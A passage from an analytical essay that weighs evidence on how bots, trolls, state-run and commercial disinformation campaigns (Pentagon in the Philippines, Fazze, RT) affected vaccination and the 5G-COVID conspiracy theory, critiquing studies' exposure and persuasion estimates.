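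Broniatowski told MedCity News that the study was not designed to measure effects on vaccination. He added that the tweets could still have affected it, because exposure to the vaccine debate leads people to delay vaccination and distrust their doctors. That argument depends on how many people saw the tweets. George Washington University was less careful when it titled its announcement *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018). The title is accurate only in the sense that these accounts added posts to the discussion.

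### What Twitter users could have seen

For *Limited Role of Bots in Spreading Vaccine-Critical Information Among Active Twitter Users in the United States* (2020), Adam Dunn and colleagues sampled 53,188 US Twitter users and recorded which accounts each one followed. They then matched those accounts against 21 million tweets about vaccines from January 2017 to December 2019, and counted a potential exposure whenever a followed account posted or shared one of the tweets.

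The median user had 757 potential exposures to vaccine content over those three years. Only 27 were critical of vaccines, less than one a month, and none came from bots. Exposure to critical material was concentrated among a few people, much like exposure to the agency's election tweets. For 5.8% of users, critical material made up most of the vaccine content they could have seen. These users were more likely to retweet bots, but only 8.8% ever retweeted one on vaccines.

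The two studies are compatible, because bots can post about vaccines at a high rate while hardly anyone follows them. Dunn and colleagues' figures are much more useful for judging influence, since they put an upper limit on what people received directly. However, their low figure for bots does not cover paid trolls such as the Internet Research Agency's, and their study, like the other one, did not measure anyone's beliefs or whether they got vaccinated.

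Research from the COVID-19 pandemic also gives little reason to blame bots for opposition to vaccines. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* reported a median daily bot score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.22 for vaccine tweets in general and 0.25 for those linking to unreliable news sites. The difference was statistically significant but small.

Bots also campaigned for vaccination. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* reports that in Spanish-language tweets from early 2021, bots made up 14% of accounts in the pro-vaccine network and 16% in the anti-vaccine one, and that the pro-vaccine bots had more impact. An earlier review, *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, cites a study in which 77% of the active bots were pro-vaccine.

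### Foreign disinformation and national vaccination rates

In *Social Media and Vaccine Hesitancy* (2020), Steven Wilson and Charles Wiysonge looked for an effect on vaccination itself by comparing countries over time, using two sets of figures.

The first was a score for foreign disinformation from the Digital Society Project, which surveys experts on each country. The experts rate how often foreign governments and their agents use social media to spread false or misleading information to influence the country's politics, choosing one of five answers from never to extremely often. A statistical model combines their answers into a score for each country and year. The second set was the World Health Organization's annual vaccination figures for 166 countries.

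Wilson and Wiysonge then used regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured factors constant. A one-point rise on the five-point disinformation scale was associated with a drop of two percentage points in average vaccination coverage "year over year". In a separate analysis, more foreign disinformation was associated with 15% more negative tweets about vaccines in the median country.

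A two-point drop is a large effect, because it would mean that disinformation had changed the outcome for about one child in fifty. It is unclear whether the drop happens once or every year. A 2026 review, *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, describes it as a 2% annual decrease. If so, a country that went from the bottom of the scale to the top would lose 8 points a year, or 40 points in five years. Declines that steep are rare except where wars or shortages interrupt the supply of vaccines, so a single drop of two points is easier to believe.

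The experts who produced the score were also asked about politics, not vaccines, so a country could score highly because of false stories about a border dispute. The regression can show that foreign campaigns reduce vaccination only if political disinformation rises and falls with vaccine disinformation or damages trust in the authorities generally. Either is possible, but the score doesn't measure vaccine disinformation or trust.

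Falling vaccination coverage could also increase disinformation. Foreign operators look for arguments that already divide a country, as the agency did with #VaccinateUS. A government whose vaccination programme is failing may make vaccination compulsory, which provokes protests that attract trolls. If this year's disinformation score predicts last year's coverage as accurately as next year's, disinformation is probably not the cause of the decline.

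Hindsight may also have affected the scores. The Digital Society Project published its first data in 2019, with scores for every year back to 2000, so experts scored many of those years long afterwards. By then they knew which countries had been through political crises, and Russian interference in the 2016 US election had made foreign disinformation a familiar explanation for such crises. The experts probably did not look up vaccination rates, but one who remembers a year as chaotic may assume that it had more disinformation, and vaccination programmes also suffer in chaotic years.

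The most serious problem is that other causes change at the same time. A regression can allow for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide trends, but not for an unmeasured event that affects one country in one period. After 2014, Ukraine had a war, a surge of Russian disinformation and severe vaccine shortages all at once. According to the 2026 review, the study adequately controlled for the main confounding factors. The review gives sociodemographic factors as an example, but these change slowly, so controlling for them would not account for the effects of a war.

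Researchers could test this by running the same regression on a service that online disinformation is unlikely to affect, such as midwife attendance at births. If the disinformation score predicted a decline in that service too, the likelier explanation would be that public services were breaking down.

Vaccination collapsed in the Philippines for a well-documented local reason. In 2015 the country was among the ten with the most confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television. The government then gave a new dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, to schoolchildren on a large scale. In November 2017 its manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. Vaccination rates fell sharply, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. If experts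 also thought that foreign disinformation was rising in the Philippines at that time, the regression would count the drop as evidence that disinformation campaigns reduce vaccination.

### The US military's campaign in the Philippines

Less than three years later, the US military began a covert campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Reuters revealed it in June 2024 in an investigation that Interaksyon republished as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). China had promised the Philippines early access to its vaccines, and American commanders feared that China was using medical aid to win allies. Chinese officials had also suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

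Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that posed as Filipinos. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and they used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". They attacked Chinese masks and test kits as well as the vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac. The US military ran the campaign from its psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, with the contractor General Dynamics IT. At least six senior State Department officials objected. An officer who took part told Reuters that the aim was to "drag China through the mud" and that the team had not considered public health.

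A parallel campaign targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East with the message that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac has said its vaccine contained no pork products. X's investigators used internet addresses and browser data to link more than 150 accounts to US Central Command and its contractors.

The campaign began in spring 2020. Facebook noticed some of the accounts that summer and complained to the Pentagon, which promised to stop spreading COVID-related propaganda but did not. After Facebook complained to the new Biden administration, the National Security Council ordered an end to anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, though some continued through April. Researchers at Stanford University publicly identified some of the accounts in 2022 as part of a pro-Western network, but the anti-vaccine campaign did not become public until 2024.

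The US government has since admitted part of this. In a document dated 25 June 2024, the Pentagon told the Philippine government that it had sent Filipinos messages "questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac" and had stopped in August 2021, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review found the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters quoted, and declined to say whether contractors were.

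The evidence that a campaign took place is very strong, but the evidence that the 300 accounts were part of it is slightly weaker. The accounts matched descriptions from former officials, and X concluded that they belonged to a coordinated bot campaign, but nobody has published technical data linking each one to Tampa. Later official documents do not always add independent evidence. For example, the Philippine Senate's (2024) background notes for a hearing on the campaign cite Reuters.

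### Whether the Philippine campaign reduced vaccination

Reuters reported that the military's accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the anti-vaccine posts or whether anyone died as a result. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that the effect was impossible to measure. No later study appears to have measured the campaign's effect on vaccination.

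If the accounts had 90,000 followers, all of them real Filipinos, and every one refused vaccination because of the posts, they would make up 0.08% of the country's 114 million people. The campaign may have reached many more people through retweets and other platforms, including Facebook, but no published figures show how many.

Alongside its account of the campaign, Reuters reports that only 2.1 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated in June 2021, against a target of 70 million. President Rodrigo Duterte was so frustrated that he threatened to jail people who refused the vaccine. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, said that Filipinos did not trust the Sinovac vaccine and that many people who died of COVID-19 need not have.

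But low vaccination in June 2021 is weak evidence that the posts had an effect. The Philippines received its first Sinovac doses only in March, after the accounts had been posting for months, so there is no earlier COVID-19 vaccination rate to compare with. Many of the posts also appeared long before their readers could get a vaccine, and persuasion often fades within weeks.

Supply also limited the number of vaccinations, because rich countries had bought most of the doses available worldwide. The government started with health workers, older people and people with existing illnesses, as *Enablers and Barriers of COVID-19 Vaccination in the Philippines* describes, and opened vaccination to everyone else in later phases. Someone who was not yet eligible would count as unvaccinated in June 2021 whatever they had read on Twitter. The country reached 70% coverage towards the end of 2023, but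 the campaign could still have caused delays, which can be deadly in a pandemic.

Filipinos who did refuse had other reasons to. The Dengvaxia scare was recent, and *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* reports that a speaker said it had reduced COVID-19 vaccination too. Many Filipinos already distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. Sinovac's vaccine was also less effective than the American ones, so some people may have preferred to wait.

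Philippine participants in *COVID-19 vaccination implementation in six lower- and middle-income countries* said that mistrust of particular brands made it harder to use the limited supplies. A successful campaign against Sinovac would produce this pattern, but so would the vaccine's lower effectiveness. In a Philippine study that asked about people's reasons, Amit and colleagues (2022) interviewed 35 people, who described brand preferences and fears influenced by misinformation, according to *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*. Such interviews can show that misinformation mattered to some people, but not that it came from Tampa.

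Some of the health experts Reuters interviewed feared that attacks on one vaccine would make people doubt others. *Behavioural and social drivers of routine childhood immunization in selected low coverage areas of the Philippines* notes that childhood vaccination fell worldwide in 2020 and 2021 as the pandemic disrupted health services. A fall in childhood vaccination would therefore not confirm the experts' fear.

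Schectman's "impossible" may be too strong. X could have records of which users received the posts. Researchers with access could check whether areas of the Philippines with more exposure later had more refusals of Sinovac than of other brands, after allowing for how each area voted and how badly the dengue scare had affected it. That would still be weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

Researchers have run randomised experiments with open campaigns. In *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues*, Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2022) showed a 27-second YouTube ad of Donald Trump's favourable comments about COVID-19 vaccines in randomly chosen US counties. They estimated that it led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties. Nobody randomised the Pentagon's campaign, and experiments that show volunteers vaccine misinformation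 cannot measure how many Filipinos saw the Pentagon's posts.

There is also no sign that the campaign changed Philippine policy. The government used Sinovac's vaccine as planned, and it remained the main vaccine available for about a year. The clearest policy change was in Washington, where the Pentagon withdrew parts of a 2019 order that let commanders run such operations without an ambassador's approval, a senior defence official told Reuters. But in February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing covert influence services.

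### Fazze and the influencers

A marketing firm called Fazze attacked two Western vaccines while the Pentagon was attacking a Chinese one. Fazze was a subsidiary of a company registered in Britain, but it operated mainly from Russia. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) gives the fullest account. Facebook removed 65 accounts on Facebook and 243 on Instagram, banned Fazze, and said it did not know who had hired the firm. Russia was promoting its own vaccine, Sputnik V, at the time, which suggests a motive but does not establish that the campaign was linked to the state.

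The campaign came in two waves. The first, in November and December 2020, mainly targeted India and Latin America. AstraZeneca's vaccine uses a modified chimpanzee virus, and Fazze's accounts posted memes, some with scenes from *Planet of the Apes*, suggesting that the vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. They also promoted petitions and blog posts that Fazze had written.

Between 14 and 21 December, Instagram accounts made about 10,000 posts with the campaign's hashtags. Many combined Portuguese hashtags with Hindi memes. The operation's Instagram posts received about 1,000 likes altogether, and most received none. About 24,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Fazze's English petition collected about 550 signatures, and its Hindi petition collected fewer than 900.

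The second wave began on 14 May 2021 and targeted Pfizer's vaccine. Within about 90 minutes, articles appeared on Medium, Reddit and a site for hackers, claiming that someone had stolen a document from AstraZeneca showing a high death rate among people who had received Pfizer's vaccine. BBC journalists later found that the key table combined out-of-context figures from different sources. Fazze then offered influencers payment, reportedly 2,000 euros, and a briefing with arguments to make and links to share.

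Two of the influencers investigated the offer instead. *Don’t blame Russian trolls for America’s anti-vaxx problem* (Zhang, 2021) recounts that the German YouTuber Mirko Drotschmann made it public on 18 May and the French YouTuber Léo Grasset did the same within a week. Journalists traced the firm, and by the end of the month it had deleted most of its articles. Facebook learned of the network from this reporting and then found the first wave, which nobody had noticed. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Ben Nimmo, who led Facebook's investigations of influence operations, said Fazze had assumed that influencers "wouldn't do any of their own homework".

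Facebook concluded that the campaign had failed to build an audience. That is clearly true of the fake accounts, but the influencers' reach is harder to judge. CyberScoop quotes Nimmo calling Fazze "an influencer operation, rather than just an influence operation". The figure of 24,000 followers leaves out the influencers' own large audiences. In December a handful of health influencers shared the petitions on Instagram, probably at Fazze's request. In May one influencer in Brazil and probably one in India posted the material about Pfizer, and both deleted it when journalists contacted them. Facebook says the paid posts attracted "some limited attention" but doesn't give the number of views.

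Both waves coincided with regulators' decisions, and the known decisions went against the campaign. Argentina, India and Brazil authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine between 30 December 2020 and 18 January 2021. In May the European Union and Brazil were considering Pfizer's vaccine for adolescents, and both approved it within weeks.

No study appears to have measured Fazze's effect on vaccination either. Confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine fell in parts of Europe in 2021, but only after reports of rare blood clots in March, when several governments suspended its use. The suspensions came between Fazze's two waves and were reported worldwide. In India, a shortage of doses held back vaccination during the severe outbreak of April and May. The influencers also deleted their posts about Pfizer, so researchers would struggle to find out who saw them.

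## How much vaccine content changes minds: exposure multiplied by persuasion

Nobody measured how the Pentagon's or Fazze's posts affected vaccination, but researchers have estimated the effect of other vaccine content by combining how many people saw each item with how much it persuades someone who sees it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 described persuasion as two steps, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it.

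For a set of posts, the average effect on a population is:

(*v*₁ × *p*₁ + *v*₂ × *p*₂ + …) ÷ *N*

Here *v* is the number of people who saw a post, *p* is the average change among those people in percentage points, and *N* is the population size. Most experiments measure only *p*, but the total effect also depends on *v*. A post that lowers willingness to vaccinate by 5 points among 1,000 viewers has the same total effect as one that lowers it by 0.005 points among a million.

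### Forced viewing in a survey

Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) ran one of the best-known of these experiments, *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*. In September 2020, before the UK or the US had a vaccine, they asked 4,000 people in each country whether they would accept one. They then showed 3,000 people in each country misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and showed a randomised control group of 1,000 factual information about a vaccine.

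At the start, 54.1% of British respondents and 42.5% of Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine. Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that these shares fell by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively, after people saw the misinformation. Each person saw five posts, so the effect was a little over one point per post if the posts' effects add together.

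A drop in firm intention is not the same as a rise in refusal, because it includes people who moved from "definitely" to leaning towards yes. About 30% of respondents in both countries were already only leaning that way. Many such people evidently got vaccinated later, since about 64% of Americans had done so a year after the vaccines arrived, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

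Survey participants also had to look at the posts and had nothing else to look at, whereas many people never come across such posts outside a survey. Heidi Larson, who led the study, said it "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment".

Guess, Nyhan and colleagues measured ordinary exposure by recording the web browsing of representative samples of Americans between October 2016 and February 2019. About 84% visited a page about vaccines each year, but only 18.5% visited a vaccine-sceptical one. If 18.5% of Americans had seen Loomba and colleagues' five posts and reacted as the participants did, the average fall would have been about 1.2 points instead of 6.4. This adjustment is rough because the browsing data predate the pandemic and leave out headlines that people saw without clicking.

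A single item may have too small an effect for most experiments to detect. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which seeing one piece of true or false vaccine information did not significantly change people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. These results don't rule out an effect of one or two points.

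### Testing 130 headlines

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) measured both exposure and persuasion in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, published in *Science*. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes their two experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine items that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing it, they answered questions about their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing a single debunked item lowered their intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by age, party or initial willingness to vaccinate, but it varied a lot from item to item.

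Asking the same people twice makes small effects much easier to detect. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 35,000 people to reliably detect a 1.5-point effect. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the first answers reduces the number needed to about 6,600.

The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared heavily, many of them from ordinary news outlets. Other participants rated each headline for qualities such as surprise, plausibility and familiarity, and for whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the rating of harm or help consistently predicted how much a headline changed people's intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more, but falsity was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for how harmful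 the headline made the vaccine seem. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or low-quality site also made no significant difference.

### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

Allen and colleagues then analyzed a Facebook dataset containing 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that users had publicly shared more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. Testing every link on people would have been impractical, so they used the results of the experiments, ratings from the public and language-processing software to predict each link's effect. They multiplied this prediction by the number of users who had viewed the link.

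The links received 2.7 billion views, or about 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users. The links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%. The most-viewed link received 54.9 million, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). That link led to a *Chicago Tribune* story about Gregory Michael, a Florida doctor who died in January 2021, about two weeks after a dose of Pfizer's vaccine. According to the story, the authorities had not linked his death to the vaccine, but the headline mentioned only their investigation.

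The table applies the formula to these figures, using the average effect of 1.5 points for flagged links. The effect of the *Tribune* headline and the views of the single flagged link are assumptions. The last column converts the total into people, as if a 1.5-point fall meant that 15 of every 1,000 viewers had changed their minds.

| Content | Views | Effect per view | Average effect across 233 million users | Equivalent number of people |
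|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged falsehood with 1 million views | 1 million | −1.5 points | −0.006 points | 15,000 |
| All flagged links together | 8.7 million | −1.5 points | −0.06 points | 130,000 |
| *Tribune* story, if half as persuasive | 54.9 million | −0.75 points | −0.18 points | 410,000 |
| *Tribune* story, if about a sixth as persuasive | 54.9 million | −0.24 points | −0.06 points | 130,000 |

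The *Tribune* headline would therefore have done as much harm as all the flagged links combined even if it were only about a sixth as persuasive as the average debunked item.

Allen and colleagues estimated that, across the full set of links, flagged content lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical content, much of it from mainstream outlets, lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports both figures in *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

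Fact-checkers don't review everything, so an unflagged post can be false, even though CIDRAP's title contrasts truthful posts with outright lies. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million. If each of those views had lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, these sites would account for about 0.9 of the 2.28 points. The main finding would still hold, because the remaining 1.4 points would be about 28 times the effect of flagged content.

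Facebook's moderation also contributed to the 46-fold difference, because the company showed links flagged as false to fewer people. Without that policy, those links might have reached far more people.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, notes that the researchers behind the 2.28-point figure selected the links that lowered intentions before making the comparison. The figure therefore does not measure the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook. Other links may have raised intentions, and the total effect of all 13,206 could even be positive.

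Allen and colleagues also measured intentions, and people do not always do what they intend. A review of 759 misinformation studies found that less than 1% looked at later behaviour, according to Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), which also ran in *Science*. Allen says good data already exist on how often vaccination intentions lead to vaccination. Using those data, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical content. A 2.3-point fall among 233 million users is 5.4 million people, so 3 million would mean that a little over half of the lost intentions became lost vaccinations. Allen calls the 3 million figure "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

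A more serious problem is that the persuasion figures come from survey participants who had to look at a headline, while the viewing figures include Facebook users who scrolled past it. Testing headlines alone is realistic, since few people read further. NJIT, a university in New Jersey, describes a study in which users had not opened 75% of the news links they shared on Facebook. But a quick glance in a feed probably has less effect than a headline in a survey. Hewitt and colleagues' 100-fold gap between survey and field effects for some political ads suggests the difference can be very large. A tenfold reduction would leave about 0.23 points, or 300,000 vaccinations.

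Some of the effect may also have faded before people could act on it, since most American adults could not yet get a vaccine in January 2021. In an experiment on immigration policy by Chen and colleagues, a three-minute video telling a personal story immediately moved opinion by 0.349 points on a five-point scale, and 0.196 points (56%) of that shift remained five weeks later. If the effect of vaccine headlines faded at the same rate, the 2.28 points would fall to about 1.3 after five weeks, and the effect of a single headline may well fade faster than that of a video.

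Repeated exposure could work in the other direction, but the formula already assumes that the tenth view adds as much as the first. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), reports that repetition increases belief most during the first few exposures. Adding up the effect of every view would then overstate the effect on people who saw many similar stories. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told *Science* that harm is probably concentrated among people who consume very large amounts of misinformation. An average can hide this rare but serious harm.

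The researchers tested about one headline for every hundred links in the dataset and used a model to predict the effects of the rest, which adds further uncertainty. Errors in the model could change the 2.28-point estimate considerably, but they are less likely to reverse the comparison with flagged content. To do that, the model would have to overstate the effect of unflagged links 46 times more than that of flagged ones. Fading effects and inattention are also less likely to reverse the comparison, because they probably reduce both figures by similar proportions.

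The dataset covered only links and left out Facebook's videos, photos and text posts. This omission lowers the total, so Allen and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They are right about the missing content, but the survey effects could still be too high for the links they did include.

### Vaccination records and reused news

No one appears to have repeated the whole Facebook calculation on another platform. In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) instead used vaccination records to estimate that antivaccine tweets led about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination between February and August 2021 (95% interval 572,000 to 926,000). They estimated that at least 430 people died as a result.

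They started with 26 million tweets that they could assign to US counties, and a text classifier labelled 2.2 million of these as antivaccine. They then took a standard epidemic model, which divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and vaccinated, and split the susceptible group into people willing and unwilling to be vaccinated. They fitted the model to county records to estimate how much faster people became unwilling when local exposure to antivaccine tweets was higher.

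This design avoids the gap between intentions and behaviour, but its measure of exposure has a flaw. For each county, the researchers averaged the number of antivaccine tweets from the places that local users retweeted, then divided by the county's own population. A county of 10,000 people therefore gets a score 100 times that of a county of a million if both retweet the same places in the same proportions. Small rural counties also had lower vaccination rates for other reasons. The model gives each county its own starting level of refusal but assumes the same background growth everywhere, so it could attribute faster rural growth to Twitter.

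Bollenbacher and colleagues checked their result by shuffling the exposure figures among counties, and the relationship disappeared. Shuffling would also remove a false relationship caused by county size, so the test can't rule one out. Even if the estimate is right, the tweets account for less than 3% of the 27 million Americans who, according to the model, became unwilling to be vaccinated during those months. The estimate also covers antivaccine tweets from everyone, with no separate figure for covert accounts.

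Van der Linden and colleagues' consensus statement from October 2025 also supports modest estimates. They conclude that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, smaller ones on attitudes and small average effects on intentions, and that few studies have measured behaviour directly. One that did found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine lowered childhood immunisation in Italy, which is also consistent with reach being important.

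In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* (2023, revised 2025), Goel, Green and colleagues examined how people reuse accurate news. From about 420,000 news links shared by American Twitter users, they identified mainstream articles that the same people tended to share alongside fake news, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets. The articles shared alongside fake news were significantly more likely to contain story lines found in misinformation, such as vaccines harming people.

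One example is a *Washington Post* headline reporting that most people dying of COVID-19 were now vaccinated. This can happen even when a vaccine works well. If 90 of every 100 people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%, vaccinated people will account for about 64% of deaths. Without that explanation, readers can wrongly conclude from an accurate headline that the vaccine is useless.

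Goel and colleagues did not measure whether the articles changed anyone's mind, and people may have shared them sincerely. In Maryland Today's *Study: Misinformation spreaders reframe news from reputable sources*, Goel suggests that people promoting misleading stories use mainstream outlets for their credibility. But in Allen and colleagues' experiment, a mainstream source made no significant difference to a headline's effect, so the outlets' reach is a more likely advantage than their credibility.

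### What the formula implies for covert campaigns

Most covert campaigns reach too few people to have much effect. About 24,000 accounts followed Fazze's Instagram network. If every follower was a real person who saw one post, and each post was as persuasive as the average debunked item in Allen and colleagues' experiment, the effect would be equivalent to 360 people changing their minds. If each follower saw ten posts and the effects added up without fading, that would rise to 3,600 at most. These figures leave out the influencers' own audiences.

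A campaign could gain more by promoting a real story. If fake accounts had increased the *Tribune* story's audience by 1%, it would have gained 549,000 views. If its headline was half as persuasive as a debunked falsehood, those views would be equivalent to about 4,100 people, more than ten times the figure for one Fazze post per follower. Fact-checkers would also have had no false claim to flag.

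Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, told *Science* that disinformation campaigns often work by selectively amplifying news, "all or most of which can be true". Meta could still remove the fake accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but the story would stay online, and real users could keep sharing it.

The campaign's effect would also be harder to measure, because it would include only the views the campaign added, and the *Tribune* story might have reached nearly all of its 54.9 million viewers without it. To count the added views, researchers would need the platform's records of which shares put the story into each person's feed, and an estimate of who would have seen it anyway.

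## 5G: health fears, burned masts and the dispute over Huawei

Average effects like those estimated for vaccine headlines are a poor guide to acts that require only a few people. In April 2020, arsonists in Britain began burning mobile phone masts, apparently because they believed that 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, was causing COVID-19. No survey would detect a few hundred arsonists in a country of 67 million. A separate dispute over 5G concerned Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment several Western governments considered a security risk. In late 2020, a group of fake experts on Twitter sided with Huawei in Belgium.

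### RT America and the earlier health scare

RT America, the Washington channel of the Russian government-funded broadcaster RT, aired its first programme on the supposed health dangers of 5G in May 2018 and seven more segments over the following year, according to Cancer Health. The broadcasts linked 5G to brain cancer, infertility, autism and Alzheimer's disease, without scientific support. One was titled "5G Apocalypse", according to Slashdot's *Russia's Anti-5G Propaganda Campaign Is Spreading Across Social Media*. *Your 5G Phone Won't Hurt You* (Broad, 2019) quotes an RT reporter who told viewers that 5G "might kill you".

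RT made these claims under its own name, so this was open propaganda rather than a covert influence operation. It also shared stories on Facebook and YouTube. No study appears to have measured whether the segments changed viewers' opinions of 5G.

Opponents of 5G reject the idea that Russia drives their movement. Americans for Responsible Technology's *The NY Times Invokes Russia and Conspiracy Theories* (2019) dismisses RT America as a network "most people have never heard of". The group was promoting a national day of protest that week, so it had an interest in denying Russian influence, but the history gives its view some support. Gallagher's *5G-coronavirus conspiracy theory is being boosted by organized disinformation campaign* (2020) reports that conspiracy theories about 5G had circulated on forums and YouTube since at least 2016, before RT took them up.

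Other broadcasters spread the same message as RT. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* (Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues, 2022) reports that KlagemauerTV, a fringe Swiss online channel, released more than 50 videos about the dangers of 5G in 2018 and 2019. Each had about 10,000 views, for a total of roughly half a million.

In spring 2019, the Brussels region's environment minister halted a 5G trial, and the Swiss cantons of Geneva and Vaud paused new 5G antennas. These decisions came before COVID-19, so the theory linking it to 5G cannot have caused them. Fortune (2020) notes that worries about cancer were already slowing 5G in Switzerland.

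RT is harder to rule out as a cause, because its first programme on 5G came about a year before the pauses and it also had a channel in French. But Switzerland and Brussels had strict limits on antenna radiation long before that programme. The upper house of the Swiss parliament voted against relaxing the Swiss limits in 2016 and again in March 2018, two months before RT America's first programme. In Brussels, the minister objected that the trial would break the region's limit. RT may have added to the worry, but older rules and local opposition are enough to explain the pauses.

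### How the COVID-19 theory began

Several people connected 5G with the new virus within days of each other. *Burning Cell Towers, Out of Baseless Fear They Spread the Virus* (Satariano and Alba, 2020) cites a tweet from 19 January 2020 that mentioned Wuhan's 5G base stations and asked "is it a disease or 5G?" A French conspiracy blog made the connection on 20 January, in an article that is the earliest example *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’* (Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe, 2020) found on Facebook.

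Langguth and colleagues date the first tweets to 21 January, perhaps because they collected tweets using keywords such as "coronavirus", which the earlier tweet does not contain. All three dates are before 22 January, when a Belgian newspaper published the doctor's interview that many articles call the origin of the theory.

Langguth and colleagues examined 37 of the first accounts to promote the idea on Twitter and found that 27 opposed both vaccines and 5G. The theory seems to have grown out of an existing movement, whose members fitted the new disease into what they already believed.

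The claim linking 5G to the virus spread little for two months. An automated classifier found only 23 original tweets from January that promoted it. On Facebook, public posts mentioning both 5G and the virus rose from fewer than 30 a day to between 80 and 220 a day after 27 January. Bruns and colleagues point out that the British government was then deciding to let Huawei help build the country's 5G network. That decision drew attention to 5G, so the policy probably affected the posts rather than the reverse.

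Bruns and colleagues collected 89,664 public Facebook posts from January to mid-April and read the most widely shared ones. In March and April the theory reached much larger audiences through people who were already well known:

- The singer Keri Hilson tweeted about it on 16 March. News outlets mostly ridiculed her, but their articles went to pages with at least 39 million followers.
- The Nigerian pastor Chris Oyakhilome preached a sermon about it, which appeared on pages and groups with at least 43.6 million followers.
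- The rapper Wiz Khalifa asked "Corona? 5g? Or both?" on a page with 39.5 million followers.

These figures count followers, not viewers, and one person may follow several of the pages. They are still hundreds of times larger than a typical fake account's following.

A video uploaded on 28 March also gained substantial attention before YouTube removed it on 2 April. In it, a man who claimed to be a former senior executive at Vodafone blamed the virus on 5G. *The Guardian* later identified him as Jonathon James, a pastor who had worked in sales at the company for less than a year. Langguth and colleagues found more than 1,000 tweets promoting the video, but only 40 that mentioned David Icke, the British conspiracy theorist whom many people blamed for the fires.

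Some promoters of the theory had products to sell. A YouTube channel with about 50,000 viewers was advertising "5G defense sticks" by October 2019. The company behind the "5G Bioshield", a USB stick that cost $350, registered in Britain on 20 January 2020. Its customers needed to believe that 5G was dangerous, so the company had a motive to spread the theory even if no government was involved.

### Bots and ordinary users

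In *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic*, Xu and Sasahara (2021) found few bots spreading the theory. They studied 67,523 users who took part in English-language retweeting about 5G and the virus between February and May 2020. They identified bots with Botometer and checked whether each account linked to reliable or unreliable websites. Bots that shared unreliable sites made up 1.62% of the users they labelled, while bots that shared reliable ones made up 8.82%. The two most retweeted users were Icke and David Kurten, a politician from the UK Independence Party.

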